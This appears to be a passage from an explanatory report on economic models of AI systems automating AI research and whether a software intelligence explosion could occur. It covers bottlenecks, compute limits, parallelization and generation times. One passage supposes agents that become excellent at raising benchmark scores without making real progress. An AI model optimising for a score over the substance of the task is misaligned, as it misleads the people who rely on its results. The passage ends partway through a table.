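Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of historical data would reveal little more and that researchers should run experiments. Their most direct proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group improves its software. In the historical data, the best-equipped teams may also have had the best people. Random assignment removes that connection, so any difference in progress would be due to compute.

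The same design could measure λ if it also varied the number of researchers. If teams of twenty made progress one and a half times as fast as teams of ten, λ would be about 0.6. Measuring β would take longer, because the teams would have to keep working until the easy improvements started to run out. AI agents might make such trials much cheaper. An experimenter can also start many copies of the same agent from the same code, with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with people.

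Ho and Whitfill also propose measuring how much of the progress came from better training data, by training old and new kinds of model on old and new collections of text in every combination. If data accounted for most of the progress, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely. They add that this result would not rule one out, because AI systems might be able to improve data too, by filtering it or writing new problems.

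They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in larger ones. This would show how much of the measured progress depends on scale, and whether a company with a fixed amount of compute could replace large experiments with small ones. But testing a method at the scale of the leading models takes as much compute as training one, and very few organisations have that much.

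Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for information they already have or could easily collect: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, how the company divides research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would replace several of the guesses behind the published values of r. Tadepalli's calculations suggest that the growth rate of efficiency would be the most useful figure, because it contributes more to the uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion than all the other inputs combined.

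Company records would still cover a period in which staff and compute grew together. To learn what happens when compute stops growing, a company would have to withhold additional compute from some of its research teams long enough to see whether they fell behind, and would lose some progress by doing so.

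## Activities that hold back the rest

The estimates of r treat AI software as having a single efficiency. But training a model takes several processes, research takes many kinds of work, and AI is much better at some of these than at others. The slowest can hold back overall progress even while returns in the fastest stay high.

### Two processes that both cost compute

Cunningham and colleagues consider a company that needs two processes to train a model, each of which uses compute. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so if the processes have efficiencies A1 and A2, they cost 1/A1 and 1/A2. Adding the two costs gives the overall efficiency, A:

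1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If A1 and A2 both start at 1, the total cost is 2 and A is 0.5. If AI then makes the second process ten times as efficient, its cost falls to 0.1, the total cost falls to 1.1, and A rises to about 0.91. Another tenfold gain would bring A to about 0.99. No gain in the second process can take A past 1, because the first process still costs 1.

The effect of a small improvement depends on how much of the total cost it applies to. At the start, the second process accounts for half the cost, so making it 1 per cent more efficient raises A by 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold gain it accounts for one-eleventh of the cost, so the same improvement raises A by only 0.09 per cent. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time only slightly.

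Overall progress can still speed up for a while if the process that AI improves is the expensive one. Suppose the second process costs eight times as much as the first, AI halves its cost in ten months, and each later halving takes 30 per cent less time than the one before:

| Halving of the second process's cost | Months it takes | Total cost afterwards (9 at the start) | Growth in overall efficiency per month |
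|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 6.1% |
| Second | 7 | 3 | 7.6% |
| Third | 4.9 | 2 | 8.6% |
| Fourth | 3.4 | 1.5 | 8.7% |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 1.25 | 7.9% |
| Sixth | 1.7 | 1.13 | 6.5% |
| Seventh | 1.2 | 1.06 | 5.0% |

Overall progress accelerates for about two years. About five months later, progress is slower than at the start, even though the second process is improving faster than ever. This is the growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

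A growth spurt can also end because the improving process reaches a low limit of its own, as a kernel does once it uses the whole chip. If the spurt ends instead because a partner process hasn't improved, improving the partner restarts growth and makes further gains in the fast process more valuable again. The spurt could then last longer if AI learned to improve the partner process too.

Some pairs of improvements don't limit each other like this. If one method lets a model learn from half as many examples, and another processes each example in half the time, together they cut total training time to a quarter. The savings multiply, so neither method limits how much the other can help. Cunningham and colleagues present the case where the parts add up as an example, not as a measurement of how real training divides.

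### Doing more tasks, and doing them more cheaply

Research can have the same problem. Tadepalli objects to the usual form of the Jones equation because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do, while only people can do the rest.

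AI then improves in two ways. Its capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Its efficiency is how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses similar quantities to work out how much AI could speed up any field, from cancer drugs to software design, and adds a third, the strength of the bottlenecks. (He is not the Charles Jones of the equation.)

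In Tadepalli's model, the strength of the bottlenecks depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is zero, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so extra work on one task is useless without more work on the others. If σ is between zero and one, extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage elsewhere. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes his value, 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy.

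Now suppose AI becomes so efficient that its work is free and unlimited, but it can still do only some of the tasks. The company moves all its people to the remaining tasks, and how much they can do there sets a limit on research as a whole. If α is the share of the work AI can do, the limit is (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the staff could achieve without AI:

| Share of the work AI can do | Most research possible with σ = 0 | Most research possible with σ = 0.61 |
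|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | about 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

No gain in efficiency can lift research above these limits. But the last 10 per cent of the work holds research back far less if σ is 0.61 than if it is zero. Without an estimate of σ, we can conclude little about an explosion from the claim that some tasks will remain human.

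Greater capability without greater efficiency fails for a different reason. Learning new tasks only divides the same chips among more tasks. If a company employs 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, it has at most 2,000 researchers' worth of effort, however many tasks the AI can do.

In this model, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above one. Efficiency returns are the r estimated earlier. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

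### From time horizons to a share of the work

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share AI can do from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Since 2023, the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

To turn a horizon into a share of work, he assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. If the horizon is four hours, AI's share is the proportion of all working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than four hours. He estimated this proportion from 96 software and research tasks that METR had paid skilled people to complete, and fitted a Pareto distribution to the longer ones. With this distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human-only work. He puts the fraction at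 about 60 per cent, so if people still had to do half of the work, the next three doublings would reduce their share to 20, 8 and 3 per cent.

Part of the growth in horizons comes from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to software. On that basis, better software alone shrinks the human-only share by about 1.16 log points a year, or roughly two-thirds. With σ at 0.61 and research effort growing by 0.86 log points a year, the capability condition requires the share to shrink by only (1 − 0.61) × 0.86, or about 0.34 log points a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives capability returns of 3.45.

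Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, the source of the earlier range for r, also drew the inputs to the capability condition at random:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it is above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

In 37 per cent of the simulations, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not get cheaper fast enough. The reverse happened in 7 per cent, and both conditions failed in another 7 per cent. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of cases. So if the model is right, the cost of running AI researchers is a more likely obstacle than the tasks they can't do.

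Tadepalli does not call 49 per cent the probability of an explosion. He chose the range for each input to cover the published estimates, and other reasonable ranges would have produced a different percentage. For example, he gave every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 the same weight, which reflects ignorance about σ rather than evidence that these values are equally likely. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, and the model leaves out experimental compute.

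The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. It relies on only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people longer than four hours. If Tadepalli had used all the tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would have automated about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and capability returns would have been about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead gives about 1.3. The condition is still met with either change alone, but both together reduce returns to about 0.5.

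A more serious problem with using length to measure difficulty is that short tasks may still be hard to automate. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Choosing a research direction may take only an hour but have none of these features. A model with a sixteen-hour horizon might still do it badly, yet Tadepalli's method would count the task as automated. The tasks most likely to become bottlenecks are therefore the ones his data cover least. His model also treats AI with better research taste than any human as merely more efficient at that task, which omits an effect that could contribute to an explosion.

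### Apples within reach

Tadepalli's central estimates suggest that AI takes over research tasks quickly. But *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the observation that although AI agents already improve AI software without human help, the improvements soon run out.

They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while a robot picks faster and more cheaply but can't reach the top. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and agents, and s_H and s_A the speed at which each finds apples. Then:

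apples left = h e^(−s_H x_H − s_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−s_H x_H)

The first term counts the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (s_A is 1 and s_H is 0.1). After one unit of spending, agents would have picked 38 per cent of the apples and people 10 per cent. After ten units, agents would have picked 60 per cent and people 63 per cent. Doubling that spending would bring people to 86 per cent and leave agents at 60. This is why Cunningham and Shetty say that one agent may be as good as one person, but two agents are not as good as two people.

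In this example, a company would do best to spend the first 2.6 units on agents and everything after that on people. By that point the agents have picked more than 90 per cent of the apples they can reach, so the next dollar produces more progress if it is spent on a person. AI produces a jump in progress, after which people continue at the same proportional rate as before. A stronger model with a longer reach would produce another jump. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

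Their evidence, from March 2026 and earlier, includes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Over two days, his agent tried about 700 changes to the code for training a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. They included adjustments to numerical settings and even a change of random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices.

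The NanoGPT contest shows a similar contrast. Two of the improvements that AI helped to find saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent of the training time, whereas Muon, which came from human research, saved 21 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because Muon came early, when there was more time to save. More generally, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work before getting stuck, though they call this estimate very loose.

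The model allows an explosion because picking apples can make the next robot taller. Suppose each apple adds one centimetre of reach, and a robot has just grown by 10 centimetres. If the newly reachable stretch of tree holds 12 apples, the next robot grows by 12 centimetres, the one after by 14.4, and so on for as long as the apples stay that dense. If it holds 8, the next robot grows by 8 centimetres, then 6.4, and total growth, including the first 10 centimetres, never exceeds 50. For time horizons to explode, each doubling must let agents find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon.

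Historical estimates of r can't show whether this will happen, because they combine easy and hard discoveries in one number, as do the usual models of AI research. Two versions of a program could be equally fast, one because people had found a few deep improvements and the other because agents had found hundreds of small ones. Agents would have many more improvements left to find in the first. Cunningham and Shetty have only rough sketches of how many improvements are within reach in each kind of work. They expect relatively few in pretraining, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive, and more in cheap experiments with prompts and harnesses.

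Tadepalli points out that their model treats AI labour as abundant, so the cost of running agents never becomes a limit. The model also leaves out the help agents give to people, which may still be the larger part of AI's contribution.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A feedback loop in AI research requires AI to be good at AI research, not at running a business or teaching a child. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce most of the economic value.

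The loop can accelerate regardless of what happens to broad capabilities, if better algorithms improve narrow ones strongly enough. AI might then advance faster and faster in mathematics, coding and other work that a computer can check, while its usefulness elsewhere kept rising at the old pace. This could happen if AI needed only more training to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but also needed data that nobody had collected for other work. Observers might miss the acceleration entirely if they looked only at economic growth, or overestimate its effects if they looked only at coding tests.

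Broad capabilities could become a bottleneck for the loop itself if AI research also needs them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents could become excellent at raising benchmark scores without getting better at making the major breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. Narrow progress would then produce more narrow progress until it ran out. But they also suggest that the loop might escape this limit if a system that was only trying to raise its benchmark score happened to find a method for learning from very few examples, because that method would help almost everywhere.

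### Evidence on judgement and integration

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do research without a ready-made score. They took two strong papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The original authors then graded the agents' work.

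The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

Anthropic's agents did far better in the experiment on supervising stronger models, probably because people had given them a scoring rule. The agents in the NeurIPS test had to decide for themselves what counted as an answer. Two papers are very little evidence, and researchers may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own. Still, the test is close to a direct test of the work a full research loop would require, and the agents failed at the part that needed judgement.

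In ordinary software development, the bottleneck seems to be between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026).

These numbers fit the two-process formula. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and left everything else unchanged, a 30 per cent rise in releases would mean that coding had made up about 36 per cent of the work. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would then rise by only about 56 per cent. The calculation assumes that all the additional code was useful and that releases stayed the same size, but some of the code may have gone into larger releases or into projects nobody wanted.

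An AI company doesn't need customers to download its experimental code, so it avoids some of these obstacles. But it still has to decide which changes to trust and combine those changes in one model, and faster coding helps less with that work.

### Lambert's brakes and the reply to them

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks such obstacles will prevent a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He calls the process "lossy" because he expects losses as companies add compute and agents, with the agents increasingly repeating each other's work.

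Lambert argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but lowering that error doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after pretraining, he says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement from 2017 to 2022 about AutoML, software that searches automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

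Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle to rapid improvement is that a company could hardly use thousands of agents well on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working at once, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that uses the same arithmetic as the two-process example. If 90 per cent of a job can run in parallel, ten workers make it about five times as fast, a hundred make it about nine times as fast, and no number makes it more than ten times as fast. He expects AI systems to run out of good tasks too, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

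The third brake is organisational. People decide who gets compute, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised. He considers this a permanent but fairly small source of friction.

AI may learn to do the bottleneck tasks too. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to ten times only while 10 per cent of the job can't be sped up. If AI takes over half of that remainder, the limit becomes twenty. Tadepalli estimates that software progress cuts the human-only share by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, the limit would roughly triple every year, even if the tasks were needed in fixed proportions. A researcher's inability to think of 300 tasks would also stop being a bottleneck once an AI system could think of them.

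Lambert's own position has moved in this direction. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he described AI research as too messy for agents that pursue narrow signals. In his work on Tülu 3, an openly available language model, a small set of AI-written examples of following instructions had also improved the model's mathematics. He called this a lucky find that a step-by-step search could not have aimed for. A year later he expected AI to automate basic model research and to progress from writing kernels to choosing architectures. He still doubted that it would produce the next new paradigm, but this left a smaller part of the work to hold back the rest.

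That doesn't show that the remaining part will also be automated. Anthropic's Claude models got better at suggesting a next step when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, so AI's research judgement is improving. But the agents in the NeurIPS test still failed at open questions, and an average rate of automation can hide one essential task at which AI hardly improves. If σ is low, one such task is enough to keep the whole loop near human speed.

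Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a similar view in a note for METR. They list several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute, and AI that improves only at particular kinds of research. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

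How much a bottleneck slows a takeoff depends on how long it lasts. If automating the choice of research questions takes one more generation of models, the delay might be a few months. If it takes ten years, research will depend on human judgement until then, however quickly agents write code. Lambert expects the last two bottlenecks to be the intuition of the best researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Better judgement can reduce that time but not eliminate it.

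## Experiments, waiting time and parallel work

If AI systems learn to do every research task as well as the best people, including choosing the questions, an AI company could add researchers by running more copies. It would still have to divide the work among the copies, test their ideas on a limited number of chips and wait for each training run to finish.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

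If a company's stock of chips is fixed, better software gives it more AI researchers but no extra chips to test their ideas on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, because progress may reach a point where it can't speed up further without more compute.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between thinking and experimental compute. Let L be the amount of thinking, E the compute for experiments and R the research effort they produce together. If both count equally at the start, a common formula for R is:

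R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly one, this becomes the square root of L times E. The table shows what happens to R if E stays the same and only the amount of thinking grows:

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
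| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in thinking raises research effort by about 80 per cent, and all later increases together add only another 10 per cent. With σ at 2, careful thought can replace most experiments. A σ just below 1 also puts a limit on research effort, but the limit is so high that it might not matter for a long time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the condition for a software intelligence explosion in each case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ equals 1, r must exceed 1 divided by thinking's share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, so r would have to be above 3.

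If σ is below one, research effort has an upper limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could start an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. If thinking and compute can easily replace each other, companies should use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to pay. In their model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

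They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, pay, chip rental prices and the compute each company used for training. From these they estimated a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other.

They then repeated the calculation, assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the training run for the company's best model. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, not its raw amount of compute. This time they estimated a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

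The answers differ because compute has become cheaper while large experiments have become more expensive. If the price of compute halves but an experiment near the size of the best model needs eight times as much of it, the experiment costs four times as much as before. In Whitfill and Wu's data, salaries make up a shrinking share of research costs, so a growing share goes to compute. Companies are probably using compute in place of people if the falling price of compute is the right measure, but they probably can't do without it if the right measure is the rising cost of a large experiment.

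For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

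The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. By that estimate, research compute was nine times as large as compute for final runs, not a third as large. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly available models. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. An error of the same factor every year would not affect either estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

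The 90 per cent figure shows that experiments use most of the compute, but thinking might still be able to replace them. A company might run many experiments because compute is cheaper than researchers' time. The figure also leaves out salaries, so it doesn't measure experiments' share of all research spending.

Whitfill and Wu got similar results in most of their checks. With data from DeepMind alone, which has the best pay figures, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of one instead of above it, and its margin of error includes values on both sides.

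Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two calculations. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of each company's training runs should not have changed the answer. Instead, the adjustment reversed it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be cheap but probably too imprecise. In the formula above, doubling the amount of thinking raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. Few managers could tell these apart, but with a hundred times as much thinking, research effort would be 2 times as large if σ is 0.5 and 30 times as large if σ is 2. Randomised trials with AI agents could test much larger increases.

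### Cheaper, smaller and better-chosen experiments

Better software should also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Forethought imagines an algorithm that could train a model the size of GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, on a laptop. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments of that size.

This reply is stronger than it may seem. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs rise tenfold, so research effort does too, whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates if r is above one, just as it would if research needed no experiments.

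But this works only if experiments on older models remain useful. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the best they have. In that case, the test models have to improve as software improves, and each test takes as much compute as before. A company with enough chips for three such tests a month would still have enough for only three.

Researchers could also run smaller experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If this worked for every question, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute it would otherwise use for one. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this doesn't change whether an explosion occurs. With σ below one, it raises the limit on research effort a thousandfold without removing it, though that would still leave room for a great deal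 of progress. To remove the limit, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to predict the results of large experiments from smaller and smaller ones.

AI researchers might also choose and run experiments better. Forethought expects them to find bugs and design flaws before running an experiment, concentrate on the most promising ideas, stop each run once it has produced the important results, and compare every result with all the earlier ones. These gains could be large, but they probably have a limit too. If researchers now learn something useful from one experiment in twenty, perfect selection could make the same compute twenty times as productive. Any further gain would have to come from learning more from each experiment.

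Some research needs little compute, such as work on prompts, harnesses and short additional training. Forethought considers the possibility that a shortage of compute would lead AI researchers to abandon training and design AI systems directly. It accepts that progress may still be slower with workarounds like these than with plentiful compute.

AI systems doing research would compete with experiments for the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The growth suggests that OpenAI still considered extra AI labour worth the chips it used. If the company already had more ideas than it could test, it would do better to give those chips to experiments.

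A harder problem arises if some discoveries make no difference until a company trains a larger model, since even perfect experiments would not help then. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which T is training compute and C is the capability of the resulting model:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and algorithmic efficiency A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of the better algorithms. Real progress is unlikely to follow this formula exactly, but several of the largest past gains grew with scale.

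A shortage of experimental compute could therefore stop an acceleration altogether, but only if σ is below one and the compute needed for a useful experiment doesn't fall much as software improves. Nobody has shown that both are true. There is better evidence that a fixed stock of chips would make progress slower than we would expect from the number of AI researchers alone.

### When more researchers stop helping

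The Jones equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but sets no limit on how fast a large enough team can make progress. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers join, they will not double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over.

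Doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, since a second factory can do the same work. Research is different because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different parts of the work at the same time and then combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, usable research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that the current parallelization technology can put to use.

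Better tools can raise this limit. With an accurate simulator of the factory, engineers could test many changes at once without changing the real production line. Trammell's example from AI research is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, historical data would contain little sign of the second shortage, even if it became important once AI supplied millions of researchers.

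Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't happen all at once. One is that experiments have what he calls serial depth. In a training run, each adjustment to the network depends on the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each experiment still has to run its steps in order. The other is that researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

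New copies of an AI system can start with everything the existing copies know, and they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. But copies of one model have the same biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but he says today's AI teams are much less varied.

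What happens to an explosion depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. It improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The limit then makes no difference to whether an explosion occurs.
2. It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that the research is improving. An explosion still occurs, but more slowly.
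3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

A calculation with the Jones equation gives a sense of the differences. Take λ and β both as 0.5, and suppose AI researchers become better as well as cheaper, so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency increases the available research effort by 130 per cent. Suppose also that the limit on usable effort applies from the start. As before, one period is the time needed for the first doubling:

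| Increase in usable effort with each doubling of efficiency | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 130% (all of it) | 7% shorter | 7.5 periods |
| 115% | 4% shorter | 8.5 periods |
| 100% | the same | 10 periods |
| 75% | 7% longer | 13.8 periods |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the last row, parallelization technology improves too slowly even for steady growth. Fairly small differences in how well AI systems learn to work together therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Estimating r from past progress can't show which row applies, because r measures how much progress research effort has produced, not how much additional effort a company could use at once.

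The limit applies to the number of researchers, so it matters less if AI systems mainly become better rather than more numerous. Trammell expects each copy to improve its research taste much faster than a person could. A single excellent researcher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, but still has to wait for experiments.

Trammell proposes looking for the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. The experimenters could then give the agents better coordination tools and measure how much that size changes.

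The test would have to separate poor coordination from fishing-out, since a larger team also uses up the easy improvements sooner. It could compare 10 agents that work for 100 hours with 100 agents that work for 10 hours. Both groups do 1,000 hours of work, so if the larger one achieves less, the difference comes from working in parallel. But NanoGPT runs take only a few minutes, so the test would be better evidence about coordination than about the long sequences of steps in a full-size training run.

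### How long each generation takes

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to wait for an improved AI system before it can help them. Ord argues that this wait, called the generation time, strongly affects how an intelligence explosion unfolds and that most models leave it out.

In the Jones equation with AI researchers and fixed chips, any lasting acceleration leads to a vertical asymptote, a date before which A passes every finite level. Ord shows that this result comes from the form of the equation. He gives a different one:

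dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, so it rises whenever A does, and A eventually outgrows any exponential. But A remains finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and reaches 100 after some interval, it reaches 10,000 after a second interval of the same length and 100 million after a third, because A is squared over each interval.

Growth might follow this pattern if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord considers this possibility narrow, since fishing-out or stepping-on-toes could easily prevent it. But he argues that fast growth without an asymptote becomes the normal case once a model includes the generation time.

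If each generation takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, even if every generation squares it.

Progress reaches an asymptote only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. That happens if each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, where 12 months, 6, 3 and so on add up to 24. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the times still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The first thousand generations take about seven and a half years and the first million about fourteen.

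Ord proves that A reaches an asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the total gain has no limit. Adding the same amount each generation is therefore enough if the generations shorten fast enough. If they don't, A won't reach an asymptote however large the gains are.

Accelerating progress need not be heading for an asymptote, even if some measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. A shrinking doubling time doesn't show that an asymptote is coming either, since capability can double faster and faster while each generation takes as long as the last. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

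He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. Better pretraining methods take months to produce a new model. Each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time.

Very few people expect AI capabilities to become infinite, so ruling out an asymptote changes little. The minimum generation time matters more because it can end an acceleration much earlier, though AI could still be improving very fast at that point. Suppose each generation is 50 per cent more capable than the last, and the generation time falls from a year to a minimum of a month. Capabilities go from growing 1.5-fold a year to growing about 130-fold a year, and growth then stays at that rate unless the gain per generation also rises.

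### Retraining from scratch

Training a new model is the most obvious source of delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time for a leading model at about three months. If every generation needed a new training run of that length, there could be only four generations a year.

Forethought argues that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

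To estimate how much retraining slows the acceleration, Forethought starts from a model in which software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training must also take half as long for the whole cycle to run twice as fast, and this requires one more doubling of efficiency. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of every five, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, which is a much larger slowdown.

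Forethought also simulated an explosion in which software progress starts at about ten times its recent pace. The table gives the time until capabilities become infinite in the model, which stands for the point where they would reach some other limit:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, with an initial run of 30 days | Retraining, with an initial run of 100 days |
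|---|---|---|---|
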